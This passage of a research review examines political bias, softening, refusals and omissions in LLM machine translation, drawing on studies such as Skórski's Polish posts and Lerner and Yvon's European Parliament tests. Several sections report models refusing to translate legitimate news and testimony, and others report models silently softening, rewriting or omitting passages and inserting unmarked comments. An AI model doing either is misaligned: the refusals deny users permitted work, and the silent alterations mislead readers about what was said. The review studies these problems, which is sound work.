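Cultural differences can change a text's meaning even if its words are translated accurately. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, using texts labelled with categories such as "positive" or "offensive". Developers often translate labelled English texts into languages that have few labelled texts, and assume that the labels still fit.

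Kabir and colleagues found that the labels drift in translation, especially on culturally sensitive subjects, and that whether a label stays the same depends heavily on how similar the two cultures are. They also found that language models have cultural knowledge that earlier statistical systems lacked, and that using it can make the drift worse.

Understanding both cultures should help a translator, but it can also lead a model to soften a text, which may explain the last finding. For example, a model that knows people in the target culture rarely criticise officials directly might turn a blunt complaint into polite regret. The sentence would sound natural to a local, but a reader would no longer label it "angry". A political speech is likely to lose some of its force when a model is asked to adapt it to local customs.

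A label can drift even when the translation is faithful. A joke about the king may bother nobody in Sweden, but an exact Thai translation of a similar joke about Thailand's king could get someone prosecuted, so the label "harmless" would no longer fit. Counts of drifted labels can include such cases, so on their own they are a poor measure of unfaithful translation.

### Analyses are not translations

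Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, the paper that Gorovaia and colleagues cited as evidence about translations, in fact compared political analyses.

The document was a statement from May 2019 in which dozens of Ukrainian campaign groups and think tanks gave the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, a list of "red lines", such as holding separate negotiations with Russia. In January 2026, Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version in two conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. In each, Smirnov asked it to translate the document, then analyze its political meaning, and then describe the people who had signed it.

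The two analyses agreed on the facts but differed sharply in their judgement. In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision". In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and compared them to watchdogs. Smirnov ran each conversation only once and acknowledges that some of the difference could be due to chance, since ChatGPT's answers vary between runs.

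Smirnov didn't compare the translations, but the paper's appendix includes the Russian one. In it, the signatories still call Russia the "aggressor state", refer to Russia's "occupation structures" and object to members of the Yanukovych "regime". ChatGPT kept the terms most hostile to Russia, but in its next reply it described the statement as a manifesto that restricts the new government and echoed Russian state media's view of the people who wrote it. One text can't prove much, but this is what one would expect if having a source text limits how much a model's own slant affects its output.

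The translation has a different fault, which is that it gives a Russian reader the accusations but possibly not the whole document. ChatGPT presented it as a translation of the "main text" and offered a more detailed one on request. In the translation, the signatories call themselves "we" at first, but the sentence that introduces the red lines refers to "representatives of civil society", which looks like a summary of what they wrote.

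In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) also studied how models write about this war. Starting from neutral English statements about events, they measured whether the models' outputs were closer to Russian-oriented or Ukrainian-oriented texts from news outlets and Telegram channels. Their analysis included choices of place names. Each model's lean persisted across prompts, and standard measures of factual accuracy did not capture these leans. But a model's own writing is only weak evidence of how it translates.

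### Fifty thousand posts in Polish

The most detailed evidence that political meaning survives translation comes from Polish. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Many were about French and American politics, Black Lives Matter, MeToo and the unrest in Baltimore, and one set came from a collection of hate speech.

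Human annotators had already marked which posts appealed to any of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski wanted to know whether these labels could be carried over to Polish, which had no similar collection of labeled posts.

Claude Sonnet checked about 200 translated posts from each of ten groups and found no problem in 94.6% of them. Another 3.9% had minor problems, such as softened tone, inconsistent slang or formatting faults. The remaining 1.5% had errors such as bad grammar, untranslated passages, reversed meanings or unjustified refusals. Softening was therefore the main detected problem in at most 3.9% of posts, or 78 in 2,000.

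This is useful as a rough upper limit on the softening that the judge noticed, but Claude models did both the translating and the judging. If Claude treats a weaker Polish insult as equivalent to the English one when translating, it may well do the same when judging. Skórski reports that a human validated the scores, which reduces this concern.

The instructions were also much better than those most people write. They told the model to preserve the tone exactly, including vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression, and Skórski had refined them over several rounds, using a model as judge. Someone who pastes in a speech and types "translate this" may get a translation that softens the tone more.

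Translation can also strengthen a post's tone. Skórski gave the model a sample translation to follow, of a tweet about men in power. The English version ends with "smh" ("shaking my head"), and the Polish version ends with a strong swear word. The list of minor problems includes softened tone but not strengthened tone, so the published breakdown gives little information about how often Claude made posts angrier.

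The rate is also per post, and posts are short, so a low rate can still mean that most long speeches contain at least one softened passage, though it may be a trivial one. Suppose 4% of tweet-sized passages lose some force, independently of one another. A speech of about a thousand words is roughly as long as 50 tweets, so the chance that at least one passage loses force is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

Two of the groups allow a rough test for slant because they came from opposite sides of an American argument. In the "All Lives Matter" set, named after a slogan used against the Black Lives Matter movement, 9% of posts had problems, compared with 4.5% in the "Black Lives Matter" set. But that is only 18 posts against 9, and if each of the 27 problems were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time. Skórski attributes the lower score of the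 "All Lives Matter" posts to dialect, which forced the model to paraphrase. Neither set consists only of supporters, because people also use a slogan's hashtag to attack the slogan.

Skórski's other checks were automatic. One used LaBSE, a program that converts sentences in many languages into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between a post and its translation was 0.89. Unrelated posts would score about 0.30, and anything above 0.80 counts as strong agreement. This rules out widespread nonsense, but swapping "murdered" and "killed" would probably not lower the score much, because the two words are close in meaning.

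For the last check, Skórski trained programs to recognise the five moral values, once from the English posts and once from the Polish ones. Each program's score (the AUROC) is the chance that it ranks a random post that has a given value above a random post that lacks it. The Polish scores were typically within 0.01 to 0.02 of the English ones, so the translations kept most of the information needed to recognise the values.

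The translations could have kept each post's moral value and still been softer. If Claude had weakened every accusation by the same amount, a program trained on the weakened posts would have learned to recognise weaker accusations. The five values also don't show whose side a post is on, since a post accusing the police of cruelty and one accusing the protesters are both about care. The hashtags made the task easier too, because the instructions told Claude to leave them in English, so tags such as #BLM stayed in the Polish tweets.

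The study shows that Claude can translate rude political posts on a large scale without widespread softening. Skórski expects the result to hold for other Slavic languages, which seems reasonable. The results of Kabir and colleagues are a reason to repeat the test for languages whose speakers differ more from Americans in what they find offensive.

### Sentiment and similarity

Older studies mostly measured sentiment, meaning whether a text sounds positive, negative or neutral. Sentiment is a crude measure of political stance. For example, "The traitor is finally in prison" may count as positive or negative, depending on which word is given more weight.

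In *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) tested three open translation systems, NLLB, Argos Translate and BERT2BERT, on German, English, Spanish, Hebrew and Chinese. They used TED talks and stories from the news site Global Voices, which already existed in several languages. For a German text, they had a system translate the original into English and back, and also translate the existing English version into German. They could then compare the three German versions using a single sentiment program, which avoided confusing the effect of translation with differences between a German program and an English one.

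In most cases the distribution of sentiment changed by more than chance would explain, but the changes were usually tiny. For the TED talks, the distance between the original and translated scores was mostly below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many as 417,000 lines for a language pair, even a difference that small becomes statistically significant. Chinese was the exception, with distances up to 0.08, but the Chinese sentiment program was trained largely on reviews of products such as phones, cameras and cars, so it may not have scored TED talks accurately.

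Hartung and colleagues found no sign of a consistent bias in how sentiment changed. A system that made the talks more neutral did not generally do the same to the news stories. They also found that translations with higher BLEU scores did not preserve sentiment any better.

This is compatible with what Levit and colleagues found. TED talks contain few disputed place names, and a model can swap "militants" for "terrorists" in a sentence that is negative either way. The systems were also dedicated translation programs without the later training in good behaviour that chatbots get, so Hartung and colleagues could not have detected a shift caused by that training.

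In 2026, researchers tested whether a collection of party manifestos still resembled one another to the same degree after eTranslation, the European Commission's translation service, had translated them into English. *Study finds machine translation distorts textual similarity in political manifestos*, PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the research, reports that the pattern held in ten languages, while four showed detectable distortion.

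Similarity between manifestos can reveal some kinds of slant. If a system toned down only the nationalist manifestos, they would become more similar to the moderate ones and the pattern would change. The pattern could stay the same, however, if the system toned down all the manifestos equally. A stable pattern in ten languages is therefore some evidence against uneven treatment, but not against softening in general. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* uses speeches from the European Parliament to address a separate question, whether all parties get equally good translations.

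Sentiment programs sometimes classify texts more accurately after translation. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023) reports a test in which Google Translate put tweets into English. The programs classified a median of 65% of the tweets correctly in the original languages and 70% in English. Accuracy rose for nine languages, including Polish and Hungarian, and fell for Portuguese, Russian, Slovenian and Swedish. The overall gain may be partly due to better English programs. Translation may also have made the tweets simpler.

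### Compared with human translators

A comparison with professional translators supports the idea of simplification. *The Devil is in the Details* (Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) used 11,326 sentences from UN Security Council documents about human rights, terrorism and the protection of civilians. The UN's own translators had produced matching versions in English, Spanish and Arabic. The study compared these with machine translations between English and the other two languages by Google Translate, DeepL and OPUS, a set of open translation models.

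The machine translations used fewer rare and specialist words, which made them easier for ConfliBERT, a language model for analysing political conflict. When identifying English sentences about physical conflict, it scored 0.908 out of 1 on text translated from Spanish by a free version of Google Translate and 0.890 on the human text. The same comparison in Arabic, with text translated from English, gave 0.885 and 0.863. Not every task showed this advantage, but Osorio and colleagues attributed it largely to the lost vocabulary.

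So when a program does as well on translations as on originals, the translations may still have lost some detail. This applies to Skórski's programs too. In political texts, rare words are often the important ones. If "extrajudicial execution" became "killing", the sentence would be easier for a program to classify as conflict or cooperation, but the reader would no longer know that anyone had alleged a crime by the state. Osorio and colleagues did not test whether such losses favour one side.

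UN translators work under strict rules, but they don't handle most political texts. *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation* (Bánhegyi, 2025) examines two Hungarian opinion articles from March 2008. Hungarians had just voted in a referendum, by more than 80%, to abolish fees for doctor's visits, hospital stays and university tuition, a severe defeat for the governing coalition. One article was from *Népszabadság*, a left-wing daily close to the Socialists, who led the government. The other was from *Magyar Nemzet*, a right-wing daily close to Fidesz, the opposition party behind the referendum.

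Bánhegyi chose articles full of phrases that make no sense when translated word for word. One is *Őszödi Böszme*, roughly "the oaf of Őszöd", a nickname for the prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, who had admitted in a leaked speech at Őszöd that the government had lied. Translating it as "the prime minister" loses the insult, while keeping the nickname confuses readers. Explaining the nickname means describing the speech, and "the speech about the government's lies" favours the opposition more than "the leaked speech" does. The articles were 459 and 444 words long, and the translations ran to between 585 and 680 words. Part of the increase is normal, because Hungarian uses word endings where English needs separate words, but some of it leaves room for the translator's own account of events.

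Bánhegyi expected the translators to remember the referendum and thought they might favour a side, deliberately or not. If they did, then where a model's translation of the *Magyar Nemzet* article differs from a Fidesz supporter's, the model's may be more faithful.

The two articles Bánhegyi chose would also suit a test of models. They are almost equally long, cover the same event and come from opposite sides, so it would be easy to notice if a system explained one side's insults and deleted the other's. Two articles are far too few to estimate how often people or models make such changes. A useful comparison would need many such pairs, several human translators from each political camp, and judges who don't know which translations came from a machine.

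### What each study shows about frequency

The newest model named in any of these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. Ages in the table are calculated as of December 2026. If the table gives no release date for a study's models, the age is the minimum implied by the study's publication date.

| Study | Texts and systems | Evidence on frequency | Main limit | Age of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
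| Shafiabadi and Yvon | Stance in texts translated by twelve multilingual models | Every model failed in at least one language direction | A failure does not give the share of texts that changed | At least 7 months |
| Levit and colleagues | Loaded terms in Hebrew and English; ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 | ChatGPT-4 leaned more than the other two, and in opposite directions | Terms chosen for controversy give no rate for ordinary text | 2 to almost 4 years |
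| Kabir and colleagues | Labelled texts on sensitive and neutral subjects; language models and older systems | More labels drift on culturally sensitive subjects | A label can drift although the wording is faithful | At least 7 months |
| Smirnov | One Ukrainian statement; ChatGPT 5.2 | None, because the comparison covers analyses | One conversation per language | About 1 year |
| Shabat and colleagues | Neutral statements about the Russia-Ukraine war; several models | None for translation; each model had a stable lean in what it wrote | The starting statements had no loaded wording to preserve | At least 5 months |
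| Skórski | About 50,000 English posts in Polish; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minor problems, including softening, in 3.9% of checked posts; errors in 1.5% | Claude judged Claude, the posts were short and the instructions unusually careful | About 10 months |
| PulseAugur on party manifestos | Manifestos in English; eTranslation | Ten languages stable, four distorted | Equal softening of every manifesto could go undetected | Translations from 2026 or earlier |
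| Hartung and colleagues | TED talks and news in five languages; three open systems | Many small changes in sentiment, with no consistent direction | Sentiment can stay the same when a loaded term changes | Over 3 years |
| *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* | Tweets; Google Translate | Sentiment accuracy fell for four languages and rose for nine | Programs for different languages differ in quality | Almost 4 years |
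| Osorio and colleagues | 11,326 UN sentences; Google Translate, DeepL, OPUS | Machine versions had fewer rare and specialist words than human ones | No test of which side the losses favour | At least 18 months |
| Bánhegyi | Two opposed Hungarian articles; human translators | Too few texts for a rate | One referendum in one country | Not applicable |

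## Whether some parties' speeches are translated worse

A translation can keep a speaker's stance and still be clumsy or wrong in places. If some parties' speeches are translated worse, their politicians will look less competent to foreign readers. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, by Paul Lerner and François Yvon of Sorbonne University, tests for differences in translation quality between parties, using speeches from the European Parliament. A first version appeared in 2025 and the final one in May 2026.

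Speeches by the large mainstream groups scored higher in translation than those by the radical left and by members of no group. The difference is consistent but mostly small, and the models may not be causing it.

### Sentences in 21 languages

Lerner and Yvon took from LinkedEP, a database of 191,921 speeches, those that exist in 21 languages, which date from 2009 to 2011. They matched the versions sentence by sentence and dropped any sentence without a clear counterpart in every language. The resulting dataset, 21-EuroParl, contains 72,234 sentences by 1,094 speakers. It labels each sentence with the speaker's party and country and the parliamentary committee that deals with the topic. Dropping the unmatched sentences may have made the test easier, because human translators tend to split, merge or rewrite the most colourful rhetoric.

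The 21 languages give 420 directions of translation (21 × 20). Each model translated the test set, 23,386 sentences from 2011, in every direction, producing 9.8 million translations. The five models were Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The prompt contained only the names of the two languages and one sentence of the speech. BLEU and COMET scored the output against the human translations.

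One of the sentences comes from Jörg Leichtfried, an Austrian Social Democrat, who said in German that there is freedom of the press in Europe. The French version is *"En Europe la presse est libre"* ("In Europe the press is free"), and the Swedish one refers to the EU instead of Europe. *"En Europe, nous avons la liberté de la presse"* is also a correct French translation, but it gets a low BLEU score against that version. For any one sentence, 380 of the 420 translation directions run between two human translations, so neither the source nor the reference contains the speaker's own words.

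### The Borda count

Raw BLEU scores are not comparable across languages. Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian rely heavily on word endings, and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong, so scores are lower. Llama 3.1 70B scored around 40 into English and around 15 into Estonian. COMET's scale also varies between language pairs, probably because COMET takes the source text into account as well. In a plain average over all translation directions, those with the widest spread of scores would have the most influence.

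Lerner and Yvon therefore used the Borda count, a voting method. In each direction, the group with the lowest score gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to 7 for the best of the eight groups. A group's result is its average over the 420 directions. If a model translated every group equally well, the order would be random and each group would average about 3.5.

The eight groups range from the radical left to the unattached members, many of whom came from far-right parties such as France's National Front. The Conservatives included Britain's Conservative Party and Poland's Law and Justice, and the Eurosceptics included Britain's UKIP and Italy's Northern League. The table shows how the points are calculated for Llama 3.1 70B with just two target languages. The BLEU scores are averages over the 20 source languages.

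| Group | BLEU into English | Points | BLEU into Estonian | Points | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 39.76 | 0 | 14.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists | 41.59 | 7 | 14.47 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Greens | 39.90 | 2 | 15.29 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Liberals | 41.12 | 4 | 15.21 | 6 | 5 |
| Centre right | 41.31 | 5 | 14.63 | 3 | 4 |
| Conservatives | 40.07 | 3 | 15.16 | 5 | 4 |
| Eurosceptics | 41.54 | 6 | 14.42 | 1 | 3.5 |
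| Unattached | 39.78 | 1 | 14.72 | 4 | 2.5 |

The Socialists come first in English and the Greens in Estonian, but the radical left comes last in both. A weakness of the method is that it ignores the size of the gaps between groups. In English, the radical left is 0.02 BLEU points behind the unattached members, while the Conservatives are 1.05 behind the Liberals, yet each gap counts as one Borda point. Lerner and Yvon acknowledge the problem and suggest treating groups as tied when the difference between them is not significant.

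### Which groups came out worst

The full results use all 420 directions. The seats are those of July 2009, at the start of the parliamentary term.

| Group | Seats | Borda points on BLEU, Llama 3.1 70B | Borda points on COMET, Llama 3.1 70B | Range on COMET, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 35 | 1.06 | 0.34 | 0.34–0.94 |
| Socialists | 184 | 5.08 | 5.47 | 5.22–5.82 |
| Greens | 55 | 3.81 | 1.06 | 1.06–1.63 |
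| Liberals | 84 | 4.73 | 5.16 | 4.51–5.26 |
| Centre right | 265 | 4.65 | 5.81 | 5.81–6.72 |
| Conservatives | 54 | 3.33 | 4.32 | 3.20–4.32 |
| Eurosceptics | 32 | 3.33 | 3.44 | 3.44–4.49 |
| Unattached | 27 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.79–2.40 |

On COMET, the centre right came first with all five models, and the radical left came last with four of them. The radical left's best result on either score was only 1.41 points. The three largest groups did best, but size doesn't explain the whole ranking, since the Eurosceptics had fewer seats than the radical left and did much better.

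The points don't rise or fall steadily from left to right. Earlier researchers mostly gave models opinion surveys and concluded that the models lean left, and Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in training data. If either the lean or the imbalance in training data led directly to better translations, the radical left should have done well. This is another reason not to predict a model's translations from its survey answers.

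### How large the gap is

When Llama 3.1 70B translated speeches into English, the radical left's speeches scored 1.8 BLEU points lower than the Socialists'. The gap averaged about 1.4 points across all 21 target languages, ranging from 0.5 in Estonian to 3.2 in Portuguese.

A reader might not notice a difference of that size. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), when two systems differ by two BLEU points, human judges prefer the higher-scoring one an estimated 77.2% of the time. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that human judges rated about a quarter of system pairs 3 to 5 points apart as similar in quality. Both results come from comparing systems that translated the same texts. A small difference is even harder to interpret here, because a single system is translating different texts.

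The source language matters much more than the party, so a Lithuanian Socialist's speeches are probably translated worse than a Spanish Communist's. Llama 3.1 8B's translations into English scored 44.3 from Spanish and 26.1 from Lithuanian, a gap of 18 points, compared with a gap of 1.7 between the Socialists and the radical left.

The language a speech was given in may also contribute to the largest gaps. The radical left scored especially low in Portuguese, as did the unattached members in German, where they were 3.7 points behind the Socialists. Portuguese members made up an unusually large share of the radical left, and Austrians an unusually large share of the unattached. When a model translates into the language a speech was given in, the reference is the speech itself, and a speaker chooses words more freely than a translator does. This could widen the two gaps, but it doesn't explain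 the overall ranking, because Lerner and Yvon got the same result when they repeated the analysis without these cases.

### Whether the models are to blame

With Llama 3.1 70B, the groups' scores differed significantly (p < 0.01) in 415 of the 420 directions on COMET and in 312 on BLEU. About four would do so by chance on each metric. But the results for different directions aren't independent, because every direction uses the same sentences. If the radical left's speeches in 2011 happened to be harder to translate, the group would score near the bottom in almost every direction, regardless of what the models had learned about politics. Small groups also have few speakers, so one member who speaks often and is hard to translate could lower the whole group's score.

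Differences in translation quality between parties could instead come from the topics they speak about. Lerner and Yvon tested this by using parliamentary committees as a stand-in for topics. A two-way analysis of variance, which estimates the effects of two factors at once, showed that both topic and party mattered. For Llama 3.1 70B, topic had a significant effect on COMET scores in 417 translation directions and party in 411. For BLEU scores, the figures were 331 and 288. In most directions, the gap between parties also varied with the topic.

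Lerner and Yvon conclude that party has an effect of its own. Their analysis supports an effect separate from that of committee, but committee is a crude measure of what someone is talking about. Two members can discuss the same transport bill, one by listing its articles and the other by mocking the minister with an unusual metaphor. The analysis doesn't separate the speaker's politics from their use of idiom, irony or unusual vocabulary.

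They repeated the analysis, accounting for the language in which the speech was given. Party still affected COMET scores in most translation directions, but its effect on Qwen3 4B's BLEU scores was significant in only 179 of the 420 directions.

The scores need to be read with care because BLEU and COMET disagree about the Greens. With Llama 3.1 70B, the Greens were slightly above average on BLEU (3.81) but almost at the bottom on COMET (1.06). The models may have conveyed the Greens' words but missed their meaning, or COMET may underrate the kind of sentence Greens tend to use. The two scores do agree about the radical left and the unattached members. No human judged any of the translations, and Lerner and Yvon say human judges should confirm the results on a smaller sample before anyone acts on them.

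They also lacked the resources to run the largest open models, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They respond that the pattern barely changed between the two Llama sizes they did test. The BLEU scores support this. Between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, the Socialists' score in English rose from 36.1 to 41.6, while the radical left's deficit went from 1.7 to 1.8. So better translation did not close the gap between those sizes. But Meta, Google and Alibaba released the tested models between July 2024 and April 2025, and today's leading models are much stronger, so the result may not hold for them.

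Memorised translations are a smaller worry. The debates have been online for years and may be in the models' training data, but only 0.2% of Qwen3 8B's translations matched the reference exactly.

### How predictable each party is

The same researchers, Lerner and Yvon, looked for the origin of the gap by measuring how well each model predicts the parties' texts. They presented this work at TALN 2026, a French conference on language processing, in *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports largely the same experiments in English.

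Their measure is perplexity. If a model assigns probability P(t) to a text t of L tokens, then

perplexity = P(t)^(−1/L)

A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the text as well as if it were choosing each token at random from 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires no reference translation.

Groups whose texts had a higher perplexity tended to get worse translations. With only eight groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Before their later training, the two Qwen models had correlations of −0.88 and −0.81 between perplexity and the COMET-based Borda points, while the correlations for the other three models were only between −0.43 and −0.55. The correlations were mostly stronger when the model was also given the source text.

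Predictability may account for the unattached members' low position, but it doesn't explain the radical left's well. For Llama 3.1 70B before later training, perplexity was 17.7 for the Socialists, 19.7 for the radical left, 20.6 for the Liberals and 21.7 for the unattached members. The radical left had the fourth lowest perplexity of the eight groups, lower than the Liberals, who got far better translations, so something else has to account for its low position.

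Lerner and Yvon also conclude that the unequal treatment comes from the models' first training on general text, because the groups' perplexities before and after each model's later training were almost perfectly correlated (0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the others). Bladon and Bent had traced preferences between countries to the later stage. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how easily a model predicts a party's wording, and the second concerns which side it takes in a dispute.

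Perplexity can be measured without translations, so they could also study party programmes and debates in national parliaments, covering 36 languages. They first matched the parties' texts for length, because longer texts are easier to predict. In most languages, perplexity differed significantly between parties. They then ranked five party families in each of ten languages with a Borda count from 0 to 4, where 2 is average. Across all the models, social democrats got between 3.0 and 3.3 points, and nationalist and radical-right parties got between 0.4 and 0.8. Socialist and other left parties were mostly close to average.

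Lerner and Yvon looked at Portugal more closely and singled out the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega as the hardest parties to predict. In the party programmes, every model did clearly worst on Chega. But in the parliamentary debates, several models did slightly worse on Livre, a small green party, and on the conservative CDS than on Chega.

They expect the poorly predicted parties' texts to be translated worse too, but did not translate them. That expectation is plausible for nationalists but doubtful for the left, because perplexity is a poor predictor of the radical left's position in the European Parliament.

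### Poor quality and changed stance

Lower quality harms a speaker differently from a changed stance. Suppose a Greek member of the radical left attacks the "troika", the three institutions that supervised Greece's bailout, and the reference translation is "The troika is strangling Greek workers." One model writes "The troika strangles the workers of Greek", and another writes "The troika is restraining Greek workers." The first translation makes the speaker sound uneducated but keeps the accusation, while the second is good English but loses most of the accusation.

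BLEU would score the second higher because it shares more words with the reference. A group's low score could therefore come from bad grammar, from softening or from a faithful translation that differs from the human one, and the Borda count doesn't distinguish these causes. Researchers could apply Shafiabadi and Yvon's stance tests to each group separately to learn whether translation also changes the stance of the radical left's speeches more often.

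Readers can often notice a clumsy translation and make allowances for it, but they can't tell from the text that a speech has been softened. Clumsy translation still does political harm if it keeps affecting the same people. Lerner and Yvon urge extreme caution with automatic translation in political processes and mention the Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation in which people from all over the EU read one another's proposals in machine translation. Someone with an unpopular idea already has to work harder to persuade strangers, and a garbled sentence makes it easier for readers to stop.

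It matters little to those readers whether the cause is the speaker's party or the speaker's topics and phrasing, but a developer needs to know the cause to choose a fix. Training on more radical-left text might help if the models lack its vocabulary, but it would do little if the problem is that these speakers use more irony.

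## Omitted passages and refusals to translate

Lerner and Yvon gave their models one sentence at a time, so a missing passage would have been easy to spot. Most people paste in a whole article or speech, and the translation may leave out part of it. Suppose the ninth of twenty paragraphs in a Spanish speech describes how the police killed eleven demonstrators. That paragraph can get lost in four ways.

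| Case | What the English reader gets | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A note that the model won't translate the paragraph | Training against harmful output, worries about copyright |
| Silent gap | The eighth paragraph, followed directly by the tenth | A filter that returns nothing, or a very long text |
| Summary | "The speaker also criticised the police." | A very long text, or an offer to paraphrase instead of translating |
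| Replacement | A paragraph that the politician never spoke | The model comments on the text, answers it or continues it |

An open refusal is the easiest to catch because the reader can see that something is missing. In the other three cases, the reader would have to compare the English with the Spanish. A gap or a summary shortens the text, so someone who can't read Spanish may still notice that twenty paragraphs have become nineteen, but they don't have that clue when the model replaces a passage with one of about the same length.

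Even an open refusal helps only if someone reads the output. If a program translates thousands of articles a day and an analyst searches the translations for a name, the refused articles won't appear in the results.

### Refusals

Many refusals come from the training that makes a chatbot decline to write threats or slurs. The model treats a request to translate somebody else's threat as a request to write a new one. Other refusals come from a separate filter that checks the model's input or output.

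Kalev Leetaru of the GDELT Project, which monitors online news in 65 languages, complained about refusals in two early blog posts. According to the first, language models routinely declined to translate mainstream news articles that went against their developers' values. They also changed the tone, for example by turning "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies", and rewrote Kremlin statements so that they condemned Putin. Some added comments without marking them as such. In one example, a Russian official vows to stay in Ukraine until the "Nazis" are gone, and the translation adds that this is a false justification for the invasion, as if the official had admitted it. The second post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, adds that models blocked news about Islam, indigenous peoples, LGBTQ+ issues and discrimination far more often than other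 news.

The posts date from late August or September 2023, judging by their place in the GDELT Project's archive. They include no model names or counts. Leetaru had just been testing ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, so the complaints are probably about versions of those two that are now more than three years old.

Measured rates for that generation of models are much lower than "routinely" suggests. In the tests for *MultiSlav*, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations of a standard set of sentences, and PaLM 2 returned nothing for 0.12%. But the set has only a few sentences on sensitive subjects, such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes, and every blank involved one of those. The target language also mattered. One model translated an English sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish, but its filter blocked the translation into Czech.

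Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, examined the output of eight models in WMT 2024, a yearly translation competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to offensive or possibly copyrighted text. It treated one line of dialogue as copyrighted and offered a summary or paraphrase instead. Refusals by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large mostly involved text such as web addresses and code. GPT-4 almost never refused, and two smaller models sometimes returned nothing. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for 3%, but those shares also depend on how much of each the competition included.

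Rates can be far higher for texts about violence. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject who spent eleven years as a prisoner of war in Austria. The model left 208 of the 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences untranslated. A second attempt translated 34 of them, leaving 174 blocked, or 23% of the text. The model also left 19% of a German version untranslated, so the rarity of Ottoman Turkish was not the only reason.

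The filter rated each sentence for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. Harassment was a factor in 130 of the 174 blocked sentences. Flags for hate speech and dangerous content were most common near the beginning of the memoir, where Osman Agha is captured, and near the end, where he escapes. Tekgürler points out that testimony about an assault will naturally contain harmful language, and that quoting such language is different from using it. A filter that treats the two alike removes the parts of the testimony that a court would most want to read.

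Further training can reduce refusals. For *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B further on examples of translation, and it then refused to translate toxic text less often in each of 17 languages. When people checked a sample of texts that the original model had apparently refused, they found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The check also showed that software can make mistakes in identifying even open refusals. In Levantine Arabic, only 40% of the sampled outputs that a program had flagged as refusals were refusals.

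The few refusal figures from 2026 are low. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a safety filter blocked ten of 17,495 translations from African American English into standard English, mostly because of violent insults or sexual content that mentioned minors. Refusals were also rare in Skórski's Polish translations, even though some of the translated posts were hate speech. But no published test appears to repeat Leetaru's exercise by giving current models a day of world news.

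### Gaps and summaries in long texts

Models omit little when they translate short passages. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that human annotators of translations from WMT 2024 marked 0.2% of the characters as omissions in one language pair and 1.1% in another. However, the models in that competition translated one segment at a time, so these rates are weak evidence of how much a model would omit from a long report pasted in all at once.

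Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* that missing and invented passages increased sharply as texts got longer, and that many open models couldn't properly translate documents as long as their developers say they can handle. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) reports significant omissions in documents above about 4,000 tokens, which is around 3,000 English words, or a speech of about 20 to 25 minutes.

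One reason models omit passages is that they learn to write answers of a certain length. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) cites research showing that the examples in a model's later training limit how much it can reliably write in one go. A model that has mostly seen answers of a page or two may end a forty-page translation early or start condensing. The same paper cites evidence that models translate later sentences less well than earlier ones, which is a problem for political speeches because they often end with the demand or the threat.

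*Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that when Llama 3.1 8B was given each long document in a single request, its translations of the ten longest were clearly shorter than the human ones. Translating the documents piece by piece narrowed the gap.

Models also differ a great deal in how often they omit text. *From Outliers to Errors*, a 2026 audit of translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, found 52 major omissions or truncations among outputs it had flagged as suspicious. Grok 4.3 produced 48 of them, while GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind. Results on Pali are a poor basis for choosing a model to translate political news, but they show that one recent model can still drop text where another rarely does.

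Quality scores are poor at detecting omissions. Wang and colleagues deleted one or two sentences from translations and found that MetricX-24, a trained score similar to COMET, had limited sensitivity to the loss. Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. In *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), they generally marked fewer errors when judging a whole document than when judging it in segments. One remedy is to have the judge check the translation sentence by sentence, but then it can't penalise a source sentence that was left out entirely.

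### Invented content

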